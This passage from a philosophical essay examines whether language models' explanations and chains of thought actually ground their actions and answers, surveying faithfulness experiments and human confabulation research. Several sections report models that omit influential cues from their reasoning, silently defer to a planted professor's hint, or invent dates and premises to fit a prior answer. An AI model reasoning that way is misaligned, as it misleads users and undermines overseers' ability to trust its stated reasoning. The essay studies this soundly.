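| Compiler tuning ("competent confabulation") | Yes | No | No |
| Network tuning ("impotent diagnosis") | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tacit expert, who acts well but can't explain | No | No | Yes |
| Brute success, by chance or rote | No | No | No |

He concludes that "LLM outputs systematically lack proper basing relations". In compiler tuning the model succeeds despite its explanations, and in network tuning its good explanations don't lead to success. He links this to Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that, since the model seems to have only the first in compiler tuning and only the second in network tuning.

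He also thinks this exposes a gap in the older theories. In compiler tuning, the explanations were coherent but mostly wrong, which counts against coherentism. In network tuning, the model had direct access to the facts and still failed, which counts against foundationalism, the view that justified beliefs ultimately rest on something like direct experience. He says Haack's theory leaves out whether a person can use a correct answer, like a crossword solver who fills in the right word but couldn't put it in a sentence.

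The point about coherentism is fair, and is a version of the old objection. But foundationalists and Haack offer theories of when a belief is justified, and someone can have a justified belief about what is wrong with a network without knowing how to fix it. BonJour and Haack did require the right connection between a belief and the evidence for it. Chacón Sartori adds a connection between an explanation and an action, which is worth testing in systems that explain themselves before they act.

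### Success is not basing

But his results don't measure this connection. Someone can act on a correct diagnosis and fail, as Nadia did when she found the street door locked. Gradient clipping looks like a similar case. Clipping limits the size of gradients, so it is what we would expect from an agent acting on a diagnosis of large gradients. The remedy didn't work, but that isn't evidence that the model chose it for some other reason.

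Someone can also succeed by acting on a false belief, as the Ptolemaic astronomers did when they based correct predictions on a false theory. In the jacobi-2d case, the model may have chosen vectorisation because it had diagnosed cache misses, while the program sped up for another reason. Or it may have chosen vectorisation out of habit and made up the explanation about the cache. The action, the explanation and the result would be the same either way.

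Chacón Sartori's table of profiles has no row for agents like the astronomers, whose explanation is coherent but false and still guides what they do. Three yes-or-no conditions allow eight combinations, and the table omits three, including this one. He places compiler tuning in the row for agents whose actions aren't guided by such an explanation, but his data don't rule out the missing combination.

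In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave language models simulated organisms, each with 20 made-up genes and one hidden fault. The models could experiment on an organism, but had to commit to a diagnosis before trying to restore it to health. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. A treatment can work without correcting the fault, because changing a gene further down the chain may compensate for it. In one session, an agent ran three experiments that all counted against gene G008 as the cause. It named G008 anyway 14 experiments later, and then cured the organism. If it did so by treating G008, its treatment worked even though it was acting on a false diagnosis.

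A failure after a correct diagnosis is just as hard to interpret, because the agent may not have used what it knew, or may not have known enough to do better. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) describes a way to separate these possibilities by comparing a model that manages stock with a reference program that receives the same observations and draws the best conclusions from them. If the reference program also fails, the model's failure doesn't show that it ignored its diagnosis. Chacón Sartori has no such comparison for network tuning, where even an expert with the right diagnosis may have to try several remedies.

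Simpler tasks give better evidence that a model isn't using information it has. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model find its way around a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They describe three moves in which the model walked into a wall, although it correctly reported that the way was blocked when they asked. Using that fact to choose a better move takes no special skill. Even here, the question was separate from the decision, so the model may not have had the fact available when it chose.

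### How often success and a correct explanation coincide

We might learn something about basing from how often a successful action came with a matching explanation, but Chacón Sartori doesn't report this, and his percentages leave it largely open. Suppose there were 100 trials of compiler tuning, with 72 successful actions and 41 matching explanations. The two would coincide in 41 trials if every matching explanation came with a successful action, but in only 13 if all 28 failures had matching explanations. The overlap could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 41% of trials.

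At the top of the range, the action succeeded in every trial where the explanation was right. At the bottom, it succeeded in fewer than a third of the trials where the explanation was right and in all of the trials where the explanation was wrong.

In network tuning, 60% of actions succeeded and 90% of explanations matched, so between 50% and 60% of trials had both a successful action and a matching explanation. Although this job is supposed to show good diagnosis without effective action, at least five out of six successful actions came with a matching explanation. But matching explanations were so common overall that this too may mean very little.

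We can't use the gaps of +31 and −30 points to narrow these ranges, because a trial in which both the action and the explanation were right adds equally to both percentages and cancels out when we subtract. Chacón Sartori mentions a "paradox rate", which fell from 50% to 20% when the models reasoned for longer, although their tuning got no better. He doesn't define it, so we can't use it to work out the overlap either.

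*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) sorts a model's outputs into four groups by whether its judgement and its action were each right or wrong. In Gogleva and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 cured every organism and diagnosed 55% of them correctly, so its diagnosis and cure were both right in 55% of cases.

Even an exact overlap between good actions and good explanations wouldn't establish basing. Some programs may be easy both to speed up and to explain, and then the two would often coincide though neither produced the other. Similarly, if Barry always did well and always hoped to, his expectation of an A would match his exam results every term.

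### A coherence score that nobody took

Chacón Sartori's argument also depends on coherence, which he didn't measure. He treats it as a constant because the model had to write its reasoning in a fixed format, so his results can't support his claim that in compiler tuning "greater coherence accompanies less grounding". They show only that the success rate was above the explanation rate in one job and below it in the other.

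A fixed format probably doesn't ensure coherence either, because a model can fill in a hypothesis, a reason and an action without the action following from the reason. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and write down, before each move, their estimated chance of winning, the share of the pot they would have to put in, the rule for deciding, and a decision. In one hand Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 42% and the share at 16.7%. It correctly wrote that it should raise if the first figure was more than five points above the second, but then decided only to call. In a third of the mistakes that Wang could classify, the model's decision similarly departed from its stated rule, nearly always by being too cautious.

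In Wang's experiment, the models went wrong much more often in moving from their stated reasons to a decision than in carrying out that decision. The stated decision and the actual move differed in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases, depending on the model.

Gogleva and colleagues found a similar problem at an earlier step in the reasoning. On organisms where experiments could distinguish the true fault from the alternatives, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but got only 30% of those diagnoses right. Given a full record of experiments and the results that each of two possible faults would produce, models chose the right fault 88% to 100% of the time. Without those predicted results, they chose correctly 51% to 74% of the time. So the models could find and interpret the decisive result, but often couldn't work out what each fault would lead to.

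An agent's explanation may fail to rest on the evidence, or its action may fail to rest on the explanation. Chacón Sartori's third condition covers only the second failure. An agent that ignored its measurements, made up a diagnosis and then acted on it would meet this condition, even though its diagnosis could be right only by luck.

### The expert who can't explain

Chacón Sartori's example of a tacit expert is a craftsman who knows where to strike the chisel but can't say why. He credits her with basing and calls the language model her opposite, an "anti-craftsman" that explains everything but has nothing behind its explanations. Yet he defines basing as a connection through which actions flow *from explanations*, and a craftsman who has no explanation can't meet that definition.

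Chacón Sartori evidently means that her actions flow from her experience, which is a good kind of basing. Turri would say that they manifest her habits. But it is then hard to deny that the model's choices can be based in the same way. By Chacón Sartori's own account of compiler tuning, the model succeeds by following reliable rules of thumb from its training. If so, its choices may be based on something like experience, as hers are, although it also gives a wrong explanation. Its explanations would be no more trustworthy for that. But the model would be more like a skilled craftsman who explains the work wrongly than like someone who succeeds by luck, which is how he describes the jacobi-2d result.

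The two standards should be kept apart. A habit or an unstated rule can count as a basis for the agent's action, but it doesn't show that the agent's *explanation* reports that basis. An agent can act from a reliable habit and still give a false account of why it acted, as people often do when they confabulate.

### Two success rates for one job

The 72% success rate in compiler tuning is puzzling because a follow-up on the same kind of job found much lower rates. Chacón Sartori varied how many earlier rounds the model could see, and on average 33.3% of its actions succeeded with five rounds and 20% with ten. He doesn't explain the difference, though the follow-up may have used fewer programs or a stricter standard of success. The reversal between the compiler and the network depends on the 72% rate. If 33% of actions had succeeded and 41% of explanations had still matched, the gap for the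 compiler would be −8 points instead of +31, with the same sign as the gap for the network.

The difference in explanation rates may also come from how the explanations were judged. For jacobi-2d, the model's explanation failed because the predicted drop in cache misses didn't happen. For gradient clipping, the explanation passed because it correctly described what had *already* gone wrong, although the remedy didn't have the effect one would expect. If Chacón Sartori judged the two jobs in these different ways throughout, the explanations for the network would naturally do better, since it is easier to describe a problem than to predict the effect of a change. He acknowledges that either rate may be off by 10 to 15 points, partly because a measurement can change for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

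He takes the decline from five rounds to ten as more evidence against basing. If the model based its choices on accumulated feedback, he argues, more feedback should have helped. But with the longer history, the success rate fell from 50% to 0% on one program and rose from 0% to 40% on another. Since the software always picked the most likely token, these swings suggest that the history did affect the model's choices. Extra evidence can also confuse people who are trying to use it.

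### The author's replies

Chacón Sartori agrees that two jobs can't establish a general pattern. He says they establish a possibility, which is enough to refute the universal claim that coherent explanations are trustworthy whatever the subject. He is right, and jacobi-2d is a good counterexample. But the claim that models' outputs *systematically* lack proper basing is also general, and a possibility can't establish it. The percentages also make the evidence look stronger than it is. He describes the network experiment as ten rounds, so 60% and 90% may be six rounds and nine.

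He considers the objection that future systems may bring explanation and action together. He would welcome this, and says his three conditions would help us recognise it. They would be more useful if basing had its own test. Without one, a future system whose actions always succeeded and whose explanations always matched them would seem to have genuine understanding, even if its explanations had no influence on what it did.

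### Changing the diagnosis

A direct test would change the explanation and check whether the action changes too. Chacón Sartori didn't do this in any of his trials. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) states that a system that writes out its reasoning before steering a vehicle acts *through* that reasoning, and not just alongside it, only if overwriting a step changes the action. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the system should steer right.

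His loop would be easy to adapt, because the model writes its hypothesis before it chooses an action. Engineers would first agree on which changes suit which diagnosis. A researcher could then stop the model after it has diagnosed large gradients and substitute another diagnosis that fits the same measurements about as well, such as a learning rate that is too high. If the model now lowers the learning rate instead of turning on clipping, and makes similar switches in many other trials, its actions are responding to the content of its diagnoses. The researcher should also try rewording the original diagnosis without changing its meaning. If rewording changes the action as often as substitution does, the model is responding to the wording.

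The new diagnosis has to be credible, because an agent can reject a bad reason without ignoring its own reasons. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports that a model trained to compare good actions with bad ones followed a planted wrong rationale 28% of the time, compared with 82% before the training. The trained model was also much better at choosing the right action, so it followed the wrong rationale less often partly because its judgment had improved.

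If the action stays the same, the diagnosis may still have contributed to it, because a habit that also favoured clipping could have produced the same action by itself. The researcher would then need cases where the habit and the diagnosis would lead to different changes.

A second set of trials would change the measurements before the model writes its explanation, and leave the explanation unedited. These trials would test whether the model still diagnoses large gradients when the gradients are small. Together, the two sets would show whether the diagnosis depends on the measurements and whether the action depends on the diagnosis. Neither set would require the action to succeed. If the model turned on clipping when it had diagnosed large gradients, and made a different change when it hadn't, then it was acting on its diagnosis in the third round, even though the network got worse.

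## Whether the reasoning a model writes produces its answer

Chacón Sartori could have changed a diagnosis to see whether the action changed too. Researchers have often run the equivalent test on models that answer questions, by editing a model's chain of thought and seeing whether its answer changes. Alternatively, they add a cue to the question, such as a note that a professor favours option B. If the cue changes the answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. The first test shows whether the chain of thought affects the answer, and the second shows whether it mentions something else that affects the answer. A model can do well on either test and badly on the other.

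### Editing the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic, describes four ways to edit a model's written reasoning, using the question of what 5! equals as an example. The model writes that 5! is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, that this equals 120, and that the answer is therefore 120. A researcher can cut the text off after the first step and ask for the answer immediately. She can also change the product to 100 and let the model continue, reword the steps without changing their meaning, or replace them all with dots. If the model answers 100 after the mistake, it is relying on the written product. Rewording the steps tests whether the model relies on their particular wording, and using dots tests whether it benefits only from the extra computation that extra tokens allow.

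Lanham and colleagues found that neither phrasing nor extra computation seemed to explain why written reasoning made answers more accurate. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly from task to task, and on most tasks the reasoning of larger models was less faithful by these tests. This is not very surprising, because a model that can work out 5! without writing anything down doesn't need the written reasoning and may well answer 120 whatever it contains.

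If a model gives the same answer after its written reasoning is edited, that is weak evidence that the reasoning had no effect. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. They conclude that the step had little effect, and explain that networks often have several routes to a result, so when one is blocked another takes over. But if the written step and a remembered fact were each enough to produce the answer, the answer could be based on both and still stay the same when either one was removed. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) scores a chain of thought 0 if the model gives the same answer without it and 1 if the answer changes, but acknowledges that this measures whether the reasoning was necessary, not whether it had any influence.

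In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step of Gemma-2-9B's written reasoning, cut the text off there, and made the model continue. They used only questions the model had already answered correctly. The inserted error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials on school arithmetic problems, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Because the arithmetic errors were of a different kind from the others, they also tested numerical errors on harder multi-step arithmetic. These led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of trials, about 16 times the rate on the school problems. Jia and Mu conclude that the model's answer depends more on its written reasoning as the task gets harder for it.

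When the error didn't carry through, the model sometimes went on as if the step had been correct, and sometimes wrote something like "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". Such a correction is a response to the text. If someone slipped a false mark into Anna's list of exam results and she crossed it out, that wouldn't show that she wasn't using the list. The share of errors that carry through therefore understates how much a model uses what it has written. It is hard to say by how much. When Jia and Mu had another model sort these trials, the share it classed as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the wording of its instructions.

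A task can also be hard for a model without requiring long reasoning. Among the general-knowledge questions, errors carried through in 7.5% of trials on high-school psychology and 53.7% on a subject called "global facts", which sounds more like a test of memory. A model that is unsure of a fact may accept whatever the text asserts. It would then be basing its answer on the inserted sentence, as people base beliefs on testimony, but this wouldn't show that it needed to work anything out.

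### Planting a cue

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiment with cues. Barez and colleagues recount that Turpin's team rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, the models defended the option they chose and never mentioned the pattern.

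Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested six kinds of hint on newer models trained to reason at length. Two suggested that the model had information it wasn't supposed to have. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, give an example of both outcomes. The question is which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model normally answers Mississippian, which is correct, but switches to Hohokam when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor favours it. In one response the model writes that Mississippian seems to fit best, but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another it simply asserts that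 the Hohokam built temple mounds. A professor's opinion is evidence, so a model that defers to it need not be reasoning badly. But a reader of the second response can't tell that the model has deferred to anyone, which is a problem.

A response counted as mentioning the cue only if it made clear that the cue had changed the answer. DeepSeek-R1 did this 59% of the time for the professor's opinion, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same developer that was not trained in long reasoning. R1's rate fell to 25% when a black square marked the suggested option, and to 0% when the user replied to a first answer with "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?"

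Chua and Evans suggest that some training methods reward models for not mentioning the cue. Developers often train models with a second model that rates whole responses. When GPT-4o did the rating, it preferred the response that left out the cue in 63% to 71% of the comparisons that weren't ties. R1's developers mainly rewarded correct final answers, which puts less pressure on the model to write reasoning that looks good. The evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o was only a stand-in for the rating models that developers use.

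Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models. The models acknowledged influential hints at rates from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), so the low figures for Claude and R1 are not typical of reasoning models in general. The rates also depend on how responses are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers that followed.

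These studies all look at cases in which the cue changed the answer, whereas Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked at every response. They gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek R1, each with a note, labelled as coming from the developers, that the correct answer was A. The model mentioned the note in 283 of the 299 cases (94.6%) where the note was wrong, but in only 2 of the 146 where it was right.

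They treat the silence about helpful notes as unfaithful, but R1 solved all but one of the puzzles without any note. It would almost certainly have answered A in the helpful cases anyway, so the note may have contributed nothing to the answer that was worth reporting. Their better evidence is how often the model went back over its work, which was in about 62% of cases without a note, 45.2% when the note was right, and 99.7% when it was wrong. The model was evidently using helpful notes it didn't mention. They may have been its reason to stop checking, though not necessarily its reason for the answer, as when a student does a sum, sees that her result matches the back of the textbook, and stops checking.

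### Questions without a planted cue

Planted cues are artificial, and a model might behave differently when nobody is trying to mislead it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used ordinary questions in reversed pairs, such as whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo in New York, and whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. They had each model answer every question ten times, across 7,400 pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its mistakes matched its general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that kind.

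In the June 2025 version, the rate was 3.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget, 5.3% for DeepSeek R1, 16.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning and 19.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one case, Claude compared the release dates of two films and answered "yes" 25 times out of 25 with the films in one order and 23 times out of 25 with the order reversed. It supported these answers by giving different dates for the film *Puratchikkaaran*, whose release date it had not learned.

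Perhaps the model was already going to answer "yes" and made up a date to fit. Or perhaps the wording of the question affected which date it came up with, and the date then led it to the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but favour the first, because the leanings were systematic and could be partly predicted from the model's activations before the reasoning began. Both could be true at once. A leaning towards "yes" might lead the model to write a date that supports "yes", and the answer might then depend on that date. A researcher could test this by replacing the date with one that supports "no". If the answer changed to "no", the original answer was based on the date, however the model came up with it.

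### Answers that come before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tried to read a model's answer before it had written any reasoning. They tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of two-option question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. A probe predicted the final answer from the model's activations at the last token before the reasoning. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most scores were above 0.9 on three of the four tasks.

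The answer was hardest to predict in advance on logical deduction, where the scores were only 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on this task. Gemma 2 9B got 65.4% of the deduction questions right without reasoning and 89.6% with it, while on spotting anachronisms it scored about 87% either way.

To test whether the models used this information, Cox and colleagues kept pushing a model's activations, as it wrote, in the direction that the probe associated with the opposite answer. This reversed correct answers in more than half of cases, much more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions did, but it rarely worked on a reasoning model they also tried. In some of the steered responses, the model stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. In others, it made up false premises that supported the new answer.

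When the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, something else probably produced it. Made-up premises are harder to interpret because the push continued throughout the writing. It might have changed the premises, which might then have produced the answer in the ordinary way. A researcher could check this by pasting the false premises into a run without the push. If the model drew the same conclusion, the premises were enough to produce it.

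Much larger models show the same contrast between easy and hard questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B as they reasoned. At each point, the researchers used a probe to predict the final answer, made the model answer immediately, and had a second model read the text so far to see whether it indicated an answer. On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the second model could tell what the answer would be. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates, especially for R1. Stopping the models once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

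Text that a model writes after its answer has settled can't have produced that answer. It could still help sustain the answer, since the model rereads the whole chain of thought when it writes the answer. But if the model would have given the same answer without the later text, that text was at most an additional support. Some of the written reasoning was not just for show, since passages in which a model backtracked or suddenly reconsidered appeared almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large change of answer.

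### Tasks a model can't do without writing

On some tasks, a model does not reach an answer until it has written out the steps. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, asked Qwen models whether a given digit appears an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. Without written reasoning, the models did little better than chance. When they reasoned, they counted digit by digit, and a probe's accuracy at predicting the final answer from the activations stayed at about 50% until the last digit, then rose above 90%. The pattern was the same on a second task, deciding whether two points in a network of arrows lie on the same loop, where the models could give the answer only after tracing the path.

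Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that activations in a standard language model pass through a fixed number of layers before the next token appears, which limits how many steps can each depend on the one before. A longer series of steps has to pass through the text. They define a model's "opaque serial depth" as the length of the longest computation it can do without a readable intermediate step. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) report in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that their version of this measure has grown slowly in open-weight models in recent years, mostly in line with the number of layers. They warn that some changes in model design could increase it greatly.

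But a model can need the tokens without using them to mean what a reader would take them to mean. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which rows of dots helped models solve problems they had previously failed, and others in which models trained on corrupted intermediate steps did about as well as models trained on correct ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) mentions a proposal to treat the chain of thought as a state of the computation stored outside the network, rather than as a message. In the counting task it seems to be both, because the running total that the model needs next is also what the words mean. Where a model might be using the tokens but not their ordinary meaning, rewording the steps would help to show whether it is.

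### McCain's test with invented figures

Researchers can combine a planted cue with edits to the reasoning. Suppose a model normally answers B, but switches to A when it sees a professor's note, and writes reasoning for A that doesn't mention the note. A researcher can show the model the note without the reasoning, or paste the reasoning under the question without the note. The table gives invented figures for two such models.

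| What the model sees | First model answers A | Second model answers A |
|---|---|---|
| Note and reasoning | 96% | 96% |
| Note only | 93% | 93% |
| Reasoning only | 35% | 94% |
| Neither | 5% | 5% |

McCain requires a basis to have made a difference, and to be enough for the belief when all the belief's other direct causes are gone. In the first model, the reasoning alone produces A only 35% of the time, so it usually isn't enough. It also usually makes no difference, since removing it while the note is there lowers the figure only from 96% to 93%. The note passes both tests, so the answer is based on the note, although the reasoning would have had some influence if there had been no note.

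In the second model, either the note or the reasoning would have been enough, as with Sally's good reason and her wish. The model still answers A without the note, but goes back to B when the reasoning is removed too. Both are bases of the answer. Yet a researcher who edited only the reasoning would get the same result for both models, a fall of three points, and might conclude that the reasoning was not a basis of the answer in either. She can tell the models apart only by removing the note.

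If the last row showed that the model gave A 93% of the time with neither the note nor the reasoning, its answer would have some other basis, or none. McCain doesn't specify how often a belief must survive for a reason to count as enough, so a figure of 60% wouldn't settle whether the reasoning is enough. A figure of 35% might mean that the reasoning is enough for about a third of the questions and useless for the rest. The pasted reasoning also shouldn't end with "so the answer is A", because the model could then just copy the letter.

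The second model would not have written its reasoning without the note, so the note affects the answer both directly and through the reasoning. The model is like someone who hopes for an A, looks for evidence because of that hope, and is convinced by what she finds. The evidence is then a basis of her belief, regardless of why she looked for it.

The table leaves out the weights. No model could answer without them, so if they counted as another direct cause, applying McCain's test would mean considering what the reasoning could do with no network to read it, and nothing would ever be a basis. However, McCain's list of causes consists mainly of mental states, so the weights as a whole belong in the background with a thinker's abilities and habits. But the weights also store particular facts. If a model's answer depends partly on a stored fact about who built the temple mounds, the activations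 that carry this fact should go on the list with the note and the reasoning. A general leaning towards "yes" is also stored in the weights, but it isn't information about the question. It explains the answer the way Jessie's lesion explains her beliefs, unless Turri is right that a bad habit can turn something into a reason.

The "reasoning only" row is not quite accurate, because the model still has its memory. Using questions about made-up people and places would address this.

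Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran a real experiment of this kind. Instead of removing the reasoning, they put back the reasoning that the model had written before it saw the cue. They then calculated two effects on the probability of the suggested answer:

Direct effect = P(cue, old reasoning) − P(no cue, old reasoning)

Indirect effect = P(no cue, new reasoning) − P(no cue, old reasoning)

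If we treat the table's figures in the same way, the direct effect is 93 − 5, or 88 points, in both models. The indirect effect is 30 points in the first model and 89 in the second. In the second model the two effects add up to 177 points, nearly double the 91 points that the note and the reasoning produce together, because either one alone could produce almost all of those 91 points.

In three small Llama and Gemma models, reasoning that didn't mention the professor still had an indirect effect on every task. The direct effect was usually larger when the cue was in the prompt's metadata, but the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the suggested option, so the squares seem to have worked largely by changing the argument. In a check against human readers, the program that looked for mentions of the cue missed most of them, so some of the reasoning classified as not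 mentioning the cue may have mentioned it.

### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought does not adequately explain a model's answer unless someone has checked it in other ways. They think many researchers overlook this. In their sample of 1,000 papers on the subject, 21.7% relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's computation, either in their methods or in an argument for safety. Of the 35 papers on medicine, 14 did so.

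They set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must be relevant, so that replacing it with its negation would affect the answer. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning. The reasoning must be complete, meaning it discloses every causally important factor. It must also be sound by the normal standards of logic or law.

Soundness should not be a condition on faithfulness. A model that reasons badly can be faithful only by writing down the bad reasoning it used, just as the detective who relied on tea leaves would have to mention them. In their original preprint, Barez and colleagues counted a chain of thought as faithful only if it was procedurally correct. In the later version, they concede that soundness isn't strictly required, because the model may reason incorrectly, but they still call the four conditions jointly necessary.

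Written reasoning can meet the dependence condition without being faithful. Jia and Mu distinguish whether the text constrains the answer from whether it reflects the model's computation, and there are cases of each without the other. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Researchers who traced its activations found that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead to 4. Even if the final answer then depended on the 0.8, the derivation did not show where that value came from.

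It isn't necessary either. Someone can do a sum in her head and then write down the steps she used. Her answer doesn't depend on the paper, but the paper is an accurate report. Zaman and Srivastava use a test that looks for something similar in models. They take cases in which the model gives the same answer with or without written reasoning, adjust its weights so that it unlearns one of the steps it wrote, and ask the question again without letting it write. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought they could test in this way contained a step whose loss changed the answer. The model seems to have been relying on the information in that step whether it wrote it down or not. (Unlearning could also damage other things the model knows, so this is suggestive and not conclusive.)

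Some definitions have problems because they ignore this. According to *CASE* (2026), a chain of thought is faithful if the prompt influences the answer only through the reasoning. This would exclude the person who does the sum in her head and reports it honestly. It would also count reasoning as faithful when a cue led the model to write a specious argument, as long as that argument alone then determined the answer. The definition may still be a sensible aim for training, since it ensures that the written reasoning affects the answer. *Position* (2026) favours a test that is closer to checking a report. Researchers change the factors described as decisive in the reasoning and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. For example, if a model writes that it refused a loan because of the applicant's income, it should approve the same application with a higher income.

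Checking whether answers are correct cannot replace these tests. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compares the steps an answer actually depends on with the steps that logically support it. Models had lower confidence in answers where the two sets of steps did not match, but such mismatches were not consistently linked to whether the answers were correct.

### Another basis, or part of the basis

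When a chain of thought leaves out a cue that changed the answer, the answer may have a different basis from the one stated, as with the first model in the table, where the answer depended almost entirely on the note. Or the stated reasoning may be part of the basis, with the rest left out. Zaman and Srivastava argue that much of what researchers call unfaithfulness is this second problem, incompleteness, because a short text has to leave out most of what goes on in a network.

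As evidence, they had models answer the same questions many times. In a small Gemma model, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the professor was close to 90%, though it stayed below 50% in two Llama models and hardly rose for the other cues. They infer that the professor influenced all the responses and the model only sometimes wrote this down. But a model that mentioned the professor in one response out of seven would do so at least once in 16 tries about 92% of the time, and a user normally sees only one response. Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, since Chen and colleagues found that chains of thought that left out a hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

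The indirect effects are better evidence that the reasoning is often part of the basis. How much the omission matters depends on how the parts combine. A third model might answer A 96% of the time with both the note and the reasoning, but only 20% of the time with either alone. On McCain's definition, only the two together are a basis. If a user refuted the reasoning, this model would usually give up its answer, so its stated reasons are worth arguing with even though they are incomplete. The second model in the table also reports a real part of its basis, but if a user refuted every step of its reasoning and the note stayed in the prompt, it would still answer A 93% of the time.

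## Whether people and models can tell what their answers are based on

Unlike a chain of thought, an explanation given after an answer can't help produce it. It can only report what the answer was based on, and an accurate report seems to require some way of knowing this. Psychologists have often found that people are wrong about what influenced them, even though most people assume they know their own reasons.

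### Stockings, cords and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave the position of the stockings as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

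Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an experiment that the psychologist Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier wandered past and set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third ever mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help them solve the problem. All of them said that the twirling had helped and that the swinging cord hadn't.

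People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. In another study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who read the description said it had increased the impact.

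Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked about an influence judge whether it is a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, rather than consulting a memory of what went on in their minds. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Readers rated her in four ways and said how much each fact had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, heard only a one-line summary of each fact and guessed its effect on the ratings. In the table, 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

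| Rating | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about what affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report shows awareness of an influence only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has just a general description of the case.

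### Causes that may not be reasons

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in their studies. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The influence they were testing may also have been only one of several causes. In one study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. On average, pairs like this doubled the share of students who gave the expected word (such as "Tide") from 10% to 20%. So about half of those who gave it would have done so anyway, and a student who said Tide came to mind because it was the best-known detergent may have been right.

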